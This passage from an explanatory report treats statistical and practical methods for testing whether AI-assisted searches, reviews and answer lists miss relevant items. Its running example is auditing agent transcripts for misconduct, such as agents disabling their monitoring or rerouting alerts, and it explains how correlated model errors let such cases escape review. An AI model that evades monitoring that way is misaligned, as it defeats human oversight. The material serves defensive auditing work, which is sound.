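List-and-check methods depend on a complete list of facts, which a model has to write. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models are better at judging whether an item belongs in a set than at listing the set. In one test, models saw 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter," and either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fitted. F1 for judging rose from 0.60 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.77 in the largest, while F1 for listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48. Listing did not require recall, because the models could see every candidate word.

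The researchers then asked models to correct lists of words that share a meaning. Some lists had two wrong words added, some had two correct words removed, and some were already correct.

| Reviewing model | Planted extras caught | Planted omissions caught | Unneeded additions per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

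The two smaller models caught planted extras six to seven times as often as planted omissions. The largest model found more of the omissions, but mostly because it suggested many more words. Some of these suggestions may have been correct, because the reference dictionary lacks some synonyms.

GPT-5.1, a stronger model, had a similar problem even when the correct answers were certain. When it reviewed lists drawn from 15 visible words, it caught 94% of the extra words and 64% of the omitted ones. But when a list was already correct, it still proposed a removal 64% of the time and an addition 54% of the time. Its detection rates exceeded these false-alarm rates by 30 percentage points for extra words and 9 points for omitted ones, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance.

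If reviewers mostly remove items, repeated review will make a list more precise without making it more complete. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a school-assessment system in which models wrote the answer keys and then reviewed them. Over successive rounds, wrongly included answers became less common and missing answers more common. An automated evaluator found 316 missing answers and 33 wrongly included ones in the keys, though it was too inconsistent for that ratio to be exact.

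### Why a perfect judge cannot certify a list

Chen and colleagues also give a logical argument that applies to people as well as machines. Suppose an assistant lists 20 employees who had access to a server, and a reviewer can ask an infallible judge whether a particular person had access. The judge would confirm all 20 names even if a 21st employee, Maria, also had access. The reviewer therefore can't tell whether the list is complete by asking only about the names on it, and would discover the omission only by thinking to ask about Maria.

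The reviewer might still think of Maria, but failing to notice an omission does not prove that the list is complete. If the reviewer knew that 21 people had access, they could tell that someone was missing, but not who. With a full staff directory, they could ask about every employee. Checking a random sample of the directory could put a bound on how many names are missing, although if a model labels the sample, its errors will affect the estimate.

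Chen and colleagues tested whether a model could fill in its own gaps without a directory by producing the list ten times, merging the results, and then judging each item separately. They predicted that this would work, but the final lists were no better overall than those from a single attempt. The merged lists contained at most 55% of the correct items. The models were also poor at removing the wrong items, probably because their own wrong suggestions resemble correct answers more closely than the wrong answers in an ordinary test do.

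Two methods worked when a short rule defined the set. When asked for a small program that applied the rule, even the smallest model scored 0.999, compared with 0.26 when it wrote the list directly. Reasoning also helped, presumably because it let the model apply the rule to one word at a time. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 0.67 to 0.98, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 0.88 to 0.96.

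But the prompt had included the rule. The same models also wrote software tests meant to accept every correct program, a harder task because they had to work out the standard from a description. Reasoning did not improve GPT-5.1's tests. It improved Claude's substantially, though they remained worse than Claude's own judgements of individual programs.

Searching agents' logs for every change to a particular file uses a rule of this kind. No such rule exists for finding every attempt to avoid oversight, so a model must read the transcripts and use judgement.

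### When a second model adds information

A judge needs access to the source to find what an output left out. Suppose an assistant selects 300 of 10,000 transcripts and a company gives the judge only those. The judge can reject harmless ones but cannot discover misconduct in the other 9,700, so calling this a second review would give false comfort. If the judge reads all 10,000 transcripts, it can find omissions, but it is doing a new search and can also miss things.

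When the judge checks a summary against a list of facts, it can find only the missing facts that are on the list. Suppose a model lists 80% of the incidents in the transcripts, and the judge notices 90% of the listed incidents that the summary leaves out. Together they find 72% of the missing incidents (0.80 × 0.90). A better judge could raise that to at most 80%.

Whether 80% is too pessimistic depends on the size of the source. In Fox and colleagues' study, a model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had written down for a set of scripted consultations. That suggests models can list nearly all the facts in a short text, despite the poor results in Chen and colleagues' one-attempt tests. But 10,000 transcripts don't fit into one prompt as a consultation does, so the company would need a list of facts from each transcript, including those the assistant rejected. A list drawn only from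 the 300 selected transcripts would repeat the assistant's omissions, and the summary could then pass every check.

A judge whose list left out a whole team could still report that every listed fact is present. The reviewer should therefore see the judge's list as well as its verdict, and compare that list with their own list of expected contents.

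## Looking for gaps with independent searches and known items

A reviewer who has listed what a search should cover can compare that list with the assistant's search record before reading any results. This takes minutes and can reveal that the assistant skipped an entire data store. Testing the search with known items takes longer, and a second, independent search may take days, so it makes sense to run the checks in that order.

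### Reading the search record

Systematic reviewers already have a standard for recording searches, the *PRISMA-S* checklist. Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021) surveyed experts to reduce it from 405 candidate items to 16. Reviewers who follow it name every database and its platform, along with any registries, websites, reference lists and personal contacts they used. They copy each query exactly as they ran it, with its date, limits and filters. They also report how many records came from each source, how they removed duplicates, and whether anyone else checked the search.

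*PRISMA-S* covers how reviewers report a search, not how well they search. A fully reported search can still be poor, but the report lets other people spot its weaknesses. The table adapts the checklist to an assistant's search of transcripts and adds rows for cut-offs and exclusions.

| Entry in the record | Possible sign of a gap |
|---|---|
| Sources | A data store on the reviewer's list is missing |
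| Exact queries | An obvious synonym is missing, or a query requires a word that many relevant items lack |
| Dates | The search ran before the latest transcripts arrived |
| Hits per query | A query returned nothing, perhaps because of a misplaced bracket |
| Cut-offs | A query matched 5,000 items and the assistant kept 500 |
| Exclusions | The screening model rejected many items by a narrow margin |

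Search filters deserve particular attention. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, describe a review on physical activity whose filter for economic research excluded an eligible study that the rest of the query had matched.

Guidance on AI adds further entries. Flemyng et al. (2025), writing for Cochrane and three other organisations that publish systematic reviews, tell review authors to report the name and version of any AI tool that makes or suggests judgements, when and why they used it, and the evidence that it is sound. They also ask authors to publish the prompts and outputs where practical. Holst, Moenck and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, propose a more detailed checklist that covers full prompts, model settings, score thresholds and separate counts of what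 the AI and the human reviewers excluded. They adapted it from existing guidelines, and no expert panel has yet endorsed it.

Many AI tools don't save enough to meet these standards. Elicit, the research assistant that Lau and Golder tested, picks the 500 papers it ranks as most relevant to a question and then screens them. It records the screening well, in a spreadsheet with a column for each criterion. Lau and Golder could see, for example, that Elicit had rejected one eligible study because the study scored 4.8 and the cutoff required more than 4.8. But they found the choice of the 500 papers less transparent and less reproducible than a database search.

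That choice caused most of the omissions. Across four published reviews, Elicit missed 125 of the studies that the original teams had included. It rejected 34 during screening, and the other 91 were never among the 500. At least 76 of those 91 were in the database that Elicit searches, so gaps in the database don't explain their absence, but nothing in the record showed why Elicit had left them out.

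Rerunning the search may not help either. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026), several librarians entered the same prompts into six AI chat tools in 2024. They received about five citations per prompt, and with most tools the citations differed from one librarian to another. Newer tools may be more consistent, but a reviewer should still save the lists of retrieved and rejected items when the search runs, because they may be impossible to recreate.

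### Testing with items already known to be relevant

In a known-item test, the reviewer collects relevant items from other sources, keeps them from the assistant, and counts how many reach the candidate set. A safety reviewer might use incidents that engineers reported by hand.

The result is the search's relative recall, which is its recall measured against the relevant items somebody has found instead of all that exist. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* (Sampson, Zhang and colleagues, 2006) used this method to test three versions of a standard filter for finding clinical trials. The filters would have retrieved 98%, 94% and 91% of the 1,456 trials from 105 Cochrane reviews that were in MEDLINE, the main medical database.

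Even a few known items can expose a bad search. If a search has 60% recall, the chance that it finds all of ten typical relevant items is 0.6 to the tenth power, or 0.6%. At 90% recall, the chance is 35%, so finding all ten doesn't distinguish a good search from an excellent one.

Measuring recall precisely takes more items. If a search finds a share r of n known items, the approximate 95% margin of error is

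1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n).

With r at 90% and n at 100, this gives plus or minus six percentage points, so Sampson and colleagues suggest using about 100 items. The approximation is poor for small samples. If a search finds 18 of 20 known items, an exact calculation puts recall between 68% and 99%.

When a search misses a known item, the reviewer should check whether any of the sources contained it. *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* reports that searches of MEDLINE and EMBASE, another large medical database, found 256 of the 302 studies in nine reviews. In one review, the searches missed 14 of 51 studies although the databases held all 14, so the queries caused the misses. Sampson and colleagues instead found gaps in the source. Their best filter retrieved 98% of the trials in MEDLINE, but MEDLINE held only 72% of the trials in the reviews, so using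 the filter on MEDLINE alone would have found about 71%.

The known items should also come from the topic under review. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* examined three-database combinations with an overall recall of 96% across many reviews, but an individual review still had a 30% to 33% chance of missing more than 5% of its references. Misses tend to cluster within particular reviews. One review accounted for 10 of the 34 trials that Sampson and colleagues' best filter missed.

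### Why famous items flatter a search

Known items are usually the easiest to find, because others have cited them and they tend to use the standard terms. *Modular literature review*, which describes a method for reviewing health research, asked an international panel of experts whether its review had missed anything. Most said no, and the review already included every study the panel suggested. But 29 additional searches found four records that the review would probably have missed. One did not mention the relevant outcomes in its abstract, and a screener had mistakenly rejected another.

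A famous paper may also have been in a language model's training data, so the model can name it even if the search didn't find it. Lau and Golder chose recently published reviews partly to avoid this. The problem is less likely with private transcripts, unless the company has used old incidents to train or prompt the assistant.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the choice of known items matters. They discarded any set of model-written software tests that rejected a program known to be correct. This removed 61% to 95% of the sets, depending on which model wrote them. Before the check, the tests wrongly rejected 58% to 92% of correct programs, while the surviving sets rejected at most 5%. But the check worked best for programs similar to the known one. In one comparison, the error rate of the surviving sets rose from 1.0% to 6.4% when the researchers used correct programs from outside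 the Qwen model family.

Some sets from the weakest model passed only because they were vacuous. A search can also pass by returning nearly everything, so the reviewer should always report the size of the candidate set with the result.

### Planted items

If a reviewer knows of no real cases, a colleague can create fake ones. Before the assistant starts, the colleague might add 20 fake transcripts of agents disabling their monitoring, spread across every data store, and later count how many reach the candidate set. Adding them this early tests every step, including the choice of sources, while adding them just before the screening model would test only the screening. The colleague also has to keep a list of the fakes and delete them afterwards, or they will end up in the company's incident statistics.

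Planted items are hard to make realistic. Someone inventing a case of an agent disabling its monitoring will probably use the word "monitoring," which makes the case easier to find than a real transcript in which an agent quietly sends alerts to an unused address. Planted items may also be shorter and tidier than real transcripts, and a capable model may recognise them as a test. Results on them may therefore not carry over to real items, as happened with Fox and colleagues' clinical-note judges.

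A better way to make planted items is to start with real incidents and have someone who hasn't seen the assistant's queries change the setting and wording. The reviewer can then compare how often the assistant finds planted items with how often it finds known real ones. If it finds 19 of 20 planted transcripts but only 6 of 10 real ones, the planted ones were probably too easy. A low score on planted items is more informative than a high one, since an assistant that misses easy items will probably miss real cases too.

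### Estimating the total from two searches

A second search can expose gaps even if it finds far fewer studies than the first. In Lau and Golder's four reviews, Elicit found an average of 40% of the eligible studies, while the original searches found 95%. Elicit still found 11 eligible studies that the original teams had missed, even though one team had searched 15 databases. Four of the 11 were fertility trials that neither MEDLINE nor Embase listed, so searching a different source may have helped Elicit more than its AI did.

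A second reader can also recover items that the first reader saw and rejected. Flemyng et al. estimate that a lone screener has about a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. In *Charting the Growth of Social-Physical HRI (spHRI)* (2026), a second pass by small language models found 39 relevant papers that human screeners had missed. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes a study that two people had overlooked but two models identified.

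Reviewers can also use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many items both missed. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to estimate the size of animal populations. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose search A finds 60 relevant items and search B finds 50, with 40 in common. B has found 40 of A's 60 items, or two-thirds. If B is equally good at finding the items that A missed, then its 50 items are two-thirds of the total, which must be 75. This is the Lincoln–Petersen formula, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each search and m is the number found by both:

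estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75.

Together the searches found 60 + 50 − 40, or 70 different items, so about five are missing.

The formula overestimates when the overlap is small, and fails completely when there is none, because it divides by zero. Chapman's version corrects this:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 61 × 51 / 41 − 1 = 74.9.

The two versions give nearly the same estimate here. But if the searches had found six and five items, with one in common, Lincoln–Petersen would estimate a total of 30 and Chapman 20. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* applies Chapman's formula to disease records to estimate how many cases two reporting sources both missed.

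The variance of Chapman's estimate is approximately

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2)),

which comes to 8.8 in the example. The standard error is its square root, about 3, and the 95% interval runs from 70, the number already found, to about 81.

Recall estimated from the overlap between two searches can be lower than relative recall. In the breast reconstruction review, the original search found 41 eligible studies and Elicit found 16, with 12 studies in both sets. Lau and Golder counted 45 studies in all, which gives the original search a relative recall of 91%. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 54 and a recall of 76%, although with so few shared studies the total could plausibly be anything from 45 to about 65.

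These formulas assume that both searches cover the same collection, that someone has confirmed the relevance of every item, and that the reviewer recognises when both searches have found the same item. The hardest assumption to satisfy is that finding an item in one search makes it neither more nor less likely to turn up in the other. If the second searcher has seen the first searcher's results, the overlap will be artificially high and the estimated total too low.

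Suppose that another 75 relevant items are in an archive that neither search covered. The true total is now 150, but the searches still find 60 and 50 items with 40 in common, so the estimate is still 75. The reviewer would conclude that the searches had found 93% of the relevant items (70 / 75) when they had found only 47% (70 / 150). The 95% interval of 70 to 81 does not account for this error, because it reflects only chance variation in the overlap, not items that neither search could find.

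Finding one relevant item outside the candidate set proves that a search was incomplete, but no number of successful checks can prove it was complete. Known items, planted items and second searches could all give perfect results with those 75 items still in the archive. A second search can find items outside the candidate set, but only those its own queries return, whereas a random sample of the excluded pool would include items that no searcher thought worth opening.

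### How often different searches miss the same items

In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) provide data for testing the overlap method. They had people and models screen the same 1,131 titles and abstracts for a review of research on the social meaning of gaze, and confirmed 316 eligible records by reading the full texts. The table applies the Lincoln–Petersen formula to their counts.

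| Pair of screenings | Found by either | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Actually missing from the 316 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 276 | 277 | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 295 | 303 | 8 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 and a team of four assistants | 296 | 302 | 6 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 and the lead reviewer | 307 | 317 | 10 | 9 |
| The lead reviewer and the team | 310 | 321 | 11 | 6 |

The lead reviewer, the team and both GPT-5.4 runs each found 82% or 83% of the eligible records. The results differ so much because the two GPT-5.4 runs mostly missed the same records. Someone who compared only those two runs would have concluded that the search was almost perfect.

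All the figures in the last column are minimums, because the researchers could confirm a record as eligible only if it had passed at least one of the original review's four screenings. A later GPT-5.4 run picked out 13 records that all four had rejected, and two of the 13 deserved a full reading. Some eligible records were also very hard to find. Seven of the 316 passed only one of the study's nine screenings, in each case a human one.

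Pairing GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3 found 19 more eligible records than running GPT-5.4 twice, but it raised the number of papers to read in full from 548 to 820. The lead reviewer and the team found 15 more eligible records than the GPT-Gemini pair and sent only 647 papers to be read in full.

Other studies have found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing both models in a pair with more accurate ones may therefore make their remaining misses overlap more.

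Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how overlapping errors depend on each model's error rate and the correlation between them. They studied models that accept the same false claim, but the formula works equally well for two searches that miss the same relevant item. If the searches miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the relevant items, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

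share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

Suppose each search misses 20% of 1,000 relevant transcripts. If the misses were independent, 40 transcripts would escape both searches. If their correlation were 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured with one method between models from the same family, 98 would escape both. The two searches would then find 902 transcripts, but the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total would be about 917, implying that about 15 were missing instead of 98.

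Using models from different families lowered the average correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the number both searches miss from 98 to 82. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but the second search missed only 10%, the number would fall from 98 to 63. In Gorbett and colleagues' own tests, mixing families made little difference to how often both models accepted a false claim. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

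Changing the model is still much better than rerunning the same one. In Figalová and colleagues' data, misses correlated at about 0.68 between the two GPT-5.4 runs and 0.17 between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. But the gain from adding models shrinks quickly. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models used as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

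A reviewer can detect some shared errors without human labels by asking two models whether an agent tampered with its monitoring and, separately, whether it left its monitoring alone. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, this kind of check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. It cannot detect the error if both models consistently say that an agent left its monitoring alone when it had in fact tampered with it.

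A person who knows the material, a source the assistant didn't use, or a citation trail is therefore likely to add more than another run of the same assistant. In transcripts, reviewers can follow a similar trail from a known incident through its file names, accounts and support tickets. Blair and Maron's researchers found the "air truck" documents in much the same way.

### Items that only one search found

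With several searches, the number of items that turned up only once gives a clue to how many have not turned up at all. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, turns this into a probability:

chance that the next find is new = items found exactly once / total finds, counting repeats.

Suppose ten searches produce 200 finds but only 70 different transcripts, 12 of which turn up just once. The chance that the next find is new is about 12 / 200, or 6%. This isn't the share of relevant transcripts that are missing, because the same 6% could come from a few missing transcripts that are fairly easy to find or from hundreds that are very hard to find.

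The estimate assumes that finds are independent random draws and that each item's chance of turning up stays the same. Searches don't meet these assumptions. If an assistant runs one query ten times and gets the same list each time, no item appears only once, so the estimated chance of finding anything new is zero.

Even when searches vary somewhat, the estimate can make the less complete pair look more complete. The two GPT-5.4 runs found eligible records 523 times in total, and 29 records turned up only once, which gives 5.5%. The lead reviewer and the team found eligible records 522 times, and 98 records turned up only once, which gives 19%. A reviewer relying on these figures would have worried more about the human pair, which missed six of the 316 records, than about the GPT-5.4 pair, which missed 40. Two searches are too few for a fair test of the method, but further runs of GPT-5.4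 would probably have lowered its figure without finding most of the 40 missed records.

More elaborate statistical models allow for dependence between sources, but their estimates depend heavily on the choice of model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes how Rücker and colleagues applied two such models to the same data from two medical reviews. For a review on blocked bile-duct stents, a hand-selected model estimated that 82 articles were missing (95% interval 52 to 128), and an automated method estimated 127 (86 to 186). For a review on sickle cell disease, the estimates were 140 (116 to 168) and 188 (159 to 223). A team with results like these has good reason to keep searching, but it shouldn't report either estimate as the number of articles it missed.

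## Bounding what was missed by sampling the excluded items

Lawyers have long checked their document reviews with elusion tests, in which they take a random sample of the documents a review excluded, label each one as relevant or not, and count the relevant ones. In July 2026, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari developed the elusion test into a set of exact certificates for missed mass and recall, and worked out how many labels the certificates require. The certificates cover only a corpus that somebody can list in full.

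### Why labels from the candidate set are not enough

Suppose a vendor offers a method for calculating the largest number of relevant transcripts that an assistant could have missed. The method uses the reviewer's verdicts on the 300 selected transcripts and the unlabelled text of all 10,000. The vendor promises that the limit will be correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the excluded transcripts turn out to contain. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that such a method is useless:

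1. Keep the selection and the 300 verdicts as they are, but imagine that all 9,700 excluded transcripts are relevant.
2. The method has no verdicts on excluded transcripts, so its data are the same as before and it gives the same answer.
3. In the imagined case, the only correct limit is 9,700, so the method must give 9,700 at least 95% of the time.
4. It must therefore also give 9,700 at least 95% of the time in the real case, even if the assistant missed nothing.

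Everyone knew from the start that the assistant could not have missed more than 9,700 transcripts.

It is implausible that all 9,700 are relevant, and a model trained on the 300 verdicts could make a sensible guess at how many are. But the guess would assume that the missed transcripts resemble the selected ones, and an agent that quietly sends alerts to an unused address may have been missed because its transcript looks different. The proof allows estimates that rest on an assumption like this, but it rules out a guarantee without one.

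### What a clean sample proves

Let η be the elusion, the share of the excluded pool that is relevant. One item drawn at random is irrelevant with probability 1 − η, and n items drawn independently are all irrelevant with probability (1 − η)ⁿ. The larger η is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. An auditor who accepts an error risk of α can therefore rule out any η that would make a clean sample less likely than α. The largest value that remains solves (1 − η)ⁿ = α, which gives

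highest plausible elusion = 1 − α^(1/n).

If none of the 300 labeled items is a miss and α is 5%, the upper limit on elusion is 0.99%. If the true elusion were any higher, fewer than 5% of random samples of that size would contain no missed items. The 95% confidence describes how often the method is right over many audits, not the probability that this particular pool is below the limit.

When n is large, the limit is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 labels it gives 1%. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n), which is close to 1 − 3/n.

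Solving the same equation for n gives the number of items to label, provided that none turns out to be relevant. The last column is for an auditor who will run up to ten tests and wants 95% confidence in all of them together, so each test can have an error risk of at most 0.5%.

| Elusion to rule out | Labels for one test | Labels per test, for ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 29 | 51 |
| Above 5% | 59 | 104 |
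| Above 2% | 149 | 263 |
| Above 1% | 299 | 528 |
| Above 0.5% | 598 | 1,058 |

These numbers barely depend on the size of the pool. A clean sample of 299 supports a limit of 1% for a pool of 9,700 transcripts or 9.7 million. Because 1% is 97 transcripts in the first pool and 97,000 in the second, an auditor should always convert the percentage into a count.

Auditors also use different conventions for "95%" confidence. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, calculate that 1,600 clean labels put elusion at no more than 0.23%, while the rule of three gives 0.19%. The figures differ because their interval is two-sided, with a 2.5% error allowed at each end, so α is 2.5% rather than 5%.

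In the two-by-two table, 427 of the 9,700 excluded transcripts were relevant. A random sample of 299 excluded transcripts would contain about 13 relevant ones, and the chance that it would contain none is less than one in 500,000. The reviewer could have discovered the problem by reading about as many excluded transcripts as the assistant had selected.

### A full example, from missed items to recall

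Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through a corpus of 100,000 sentences. A selection rule flags 30,000 for review and excludes 70,000. The auditors want 95% confidence in the final recall figure, which depends on two samples, so they allow each sample a 2.5% risk of error.

They label 300 random sentences from the excluded pool and find none relevant. The formula gives 1 − 0.025^(1/300), or 1.22% of 70,000, which is about 855 missed sentences. That calculation treats the draws as independent, as if an auditor could draw the same sentence twice. In practice nobody labels a sentence twice, and a calculation that allows for this asks for the largest number of relevant sentences m that would still leave a 2.5% chance of a clean sample. When the excluded pool has N₀ items, the chance that all m escape a sample of n is

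(N₀ − n)/N₀ × (N₀ − n − 1)/(N₀ − 1) × …, with m factors.

At m = 853 the chance is just above 2.5%, and at 854 it falls below. The selection rule therefore missed at most 853 relevant sentences, or 0.853% of the corpus.

Recall also requires the number of relevant sentences that the rule caught. The auditors label 500 random sentences from the 30,000 selected and find 100 relevant. The obvious estimate is 6,000 relevant sentences in the candidate set, but the sample could have been lucky, and the exact lower limit at 97.5% confidence is 4,983. Recall is lowest when the rule caught as few as possible and missed as many as possible:

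recall ≥ 4,983 / (4,983 + 853) = 85.3%.

This is a recall certificate. Each limit fails at most 2.5% of the time, so both hold at least 95% of the time. A naive calculation from the same labels would give a recall of 100%, because none of the sampled exclusions were relevant.

If the excluded sample does contain a relevant sentence, the auditors look for the largest number of missed sentences that would still leave a 2.5% chance of finding so few. The limit rises quickly:

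| Relevant sentences among the 300 | Simple estimate of the number missed | Most that the rule could have missed | Guaranteed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 853 | 85.3% |
| 1 | 233 | 1,287 | 79.4% |
| 2 | 467 | 1,668 | 74.9% |

An auditor who must show a missed mass below 1% would pass if the sample contained no missed sentences and fail if it contained one. A larger sample makes the outcome less dependent on a single sentence. It also gives a stronger guarantee if it is clean, and 1,000 clean labels would raise the guaranteed recall to about 95%.

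The auditors could also divide the 5% error risk unevenly. Allowing 4% for the excluded sample and 1% for the selected one would raise the guaranteed recall from 85.3% to about 86.6%, because the excluded sample is the weaker of the two. They would have to choose the split before seeing any labels.

When someone has already read the whole candidate set, the number of relevant items in it is known, so only the excluded pool needs a sample. In the transcript example, the reviewer found 285 relevant transcripts among the 300. If a sample of 299 exclusions then contained 13 more, the assistant could have missed up to about 660, and the guaranteed recall would be about 30%. The certificate is by design lower than the true recall, which was 40%, but a reader would not conclude from it that the search was thorough.

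### Why few missed items can still mean low recall

The limit of 853 missed sentences supports a recall of 85.3% only because the selection rule caught thousands of relevant sentences. If the 500 labels from the selected side had included 10 relevant sentences instead of 100, the lower limit on the number caught would drop from 4,983 to about 290. Guaranteed recall would then drop to about 25%, even with the same clean sample of exclusions and the same missed mass of 0.853%.

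A missed mass of up to 0.5% guarantees a recall of only 50% when the prevalence is 1%. To turn a limit on missed mass into a limit on recall, the auditor therefore needs a lower limit on prevalence established from data, because a recall figure based on a guessed prevalence is also a guess.

Grossman and Cormack note that if 1% of a collection is relevant, a review that selects nothing has an elusion of 1%. If relevant items are rarer, such a review would usually pass a formal test. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 299 excluded items has a 74% chance of containing no relevant ones. The auditor would then correctly certify that elusion is below 1%, even though recall is zero.

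The same problem affects assistants that retrieve passages to answer questions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari treat each pairing of a question with a passage as an item, so 200 questions and 10,000 passages make two million pairs. If each question has five relevant passages, only 1,000 of those pairs are relevant. Finding no relevant pairs in a sample of 299 excluded ones would limit the number missed to about 20,000, which is 20 times as many as exist. They suggest targeting recall directly or certifying each question separately.

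A small difference in elusion can accompany a large difference in recall, as in the opioid-document comparison described earlier. *Results Are In*, Keeling's summary on the website of the company that sells the software, reports an elusion of 1% for the AI reviewer and 3% for the human team's workflow. Recall was 88% for the AI reviewer and 64% for the human team's workflow.

### The fewest labels that could be enough

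An auditor might hope to get by with fewer labels by choosing each item in the light of the last, or by studying the candidate set closely first. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the possible saving is small. Suppose an audit wrongly certifies fewer than m missed items at most a share α of the time, and fails to certify a pool with no relevant items at most a share β of the time. When the pool has no relevant items, the audit must then label on average at least

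(1 − β − α) × N₀ / m

items from the excluded pool, even if it has also labelled the entire candidate set.

The proof compares a pool that has no relevant items with one in which m relevant items are hidden at random. In the worked example, the audit has to rule out 854 or more missed sentences among 70,000. If 854 relevant sentences are hidden at random, each label has a 1.22% chance of landing on one, so an audit with T labels has at most a T × 1.22% chance of finding any. If it finds none, the auditor sees the same results as in the pool with no relevant items and issues the same certificate, which is now false. To keep the chance of a false certificate at or below 2.5%, T × 1.22% must be at least 97.5%, so T must be at least 80.

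The simple random sample used 300 labels. When the pool is clean, a better design could therefore reduce that number by a factor of at most about four, and it may be that no design achieves even that. Halving the number of missed items that an audit can rule out doubles the minimum number of labels, so ruling out a handful of very rare items takes many labels.

This minimum applies to guarantees that hold wherever the relevant items are. An auditor who assumes, for example, that every missed transcript scored just below the cut-off needs to sample only transcripts in that range, but the certificate is then no more reliable than the assumption.

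### Fix the selection before opening the labels

Suppose the auditors find two relevant sentences in their sample of 300. The developers add a rule that catches both, and someone recounts the same sample and now finds no relevant sentences outside the candidate set. The upper limit on missed sentences appears to fall from 1,668 to 853. But the new rule may have caught only those two sentences, in which case the number missed has fallen by two.

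Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require the auditors to fix the selection, the sampling plan and the error risk before anyone sees the labels. The developers can experiment freely on other data. They can also use a sample they have seen to improve the selection, but the improved version must then be tested on a fresh sample. Even learning that a version failed counts as seeing the sample, because it can influence what they build next.

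Fresh samples solve only part of the problem. Legal teams often sample the excluded documents, use any relevant ones to retrain the system, and repeat until a sample comes back clean. Lewis and colleagues point out that this process tends to stop when a sample happens to understate how many relevant documents remain. Suppose elusion is just over 2% and retraining does nothing to reduce it. A sample of 149 labeled documents has about a 5% chance of coming back clean. A team that draws up to ten new samples has about a 40% chance of getting a clean one.

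The team can fix this by deciding in advance how many attempts to allow and dividing the error risk among them. With ten attempts at a 0.5% risk each, it would need 263 labels per attempt instead of 149 (see the last column of the sample-size table), and its overall chance of a false pass would stay below 5%. Reports of a clean elusion test should state how many tests came before it.

The auditors must also label every item they draw. If they replace a transcript that won't open with one that does, the sample no longer represents the pool, and damaged or unusual files may be the ones the assistant failed to read. Counting an unreadable item as relevant keeps the limit valid.

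### When the labellers miss relevant items

All these calculations assume that the labels are correct. A labeller who overlooks relevant items will make a sample look cleaner than it is. If the labeller catches at least a share s of the relevant items, called the minimum sensitivity, then the share of the pool that they would label relevant is at least s × η. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore divide the usual limit by s:

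highest plausible elusion = limit calculated from the labels / s.

The correction can be large. Grossman and Cormack cite their own earlier study, in which human reviewers found between 25% and 80% of the relevant documents, and 59% on average. If sensitivity is at least 59%, the limit of 855 missed sentences from the independent-draws formula rises to about 1,450. A specialist should do better, but the expert in the opioid-document study recognised at most 73 of 83 relevant documents (88%) before seeing the AI's reasoning. At 88%, the limit is about 970.

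In the same study, an LLM labeller found 64 of the 73 documents that the expert had marked as relevant, or 88%. Cameron and Keeling both report that percentage, but it is an estimate from a small sample, and the correction requires a minimum. The true sensitivity is at least 78%, with 97.5% confidence. Dividing 855 by 0.78 gives an upper bound of about 1,100 missed sentences, at 95% confidence overall.

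False alarms can't make the limit too low, because a wrongly flagged item only adds to the count, but they can make it too high to be useful. Only 29% of the documents the AI reviewer flagged were relevant. Together with the other figures, this implies that it flagged about 17% of the irrelevant documents. At that rate, it would flag about 50 sentences in a sample of 300 irrelevant ones, and the auditors could certify almost nothing.

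A person can check the items the model flags and overrule the false alarms. If the model catches 78% of relevant items and the person recognises 88% of those, together they catch 69%, so the auditors divide the limit by 0.69. They can set a much lower limit this way than with a person working alone, because the model can label far more items. Suppose the model labels 3,000 sentences from the excluded pool and flags 510, and the person finds none of them relevant. The limit is then about 125 missed sentences. If the person had instead read 510 random sentences from the pool and found none relevant, the limit would have been about 570.

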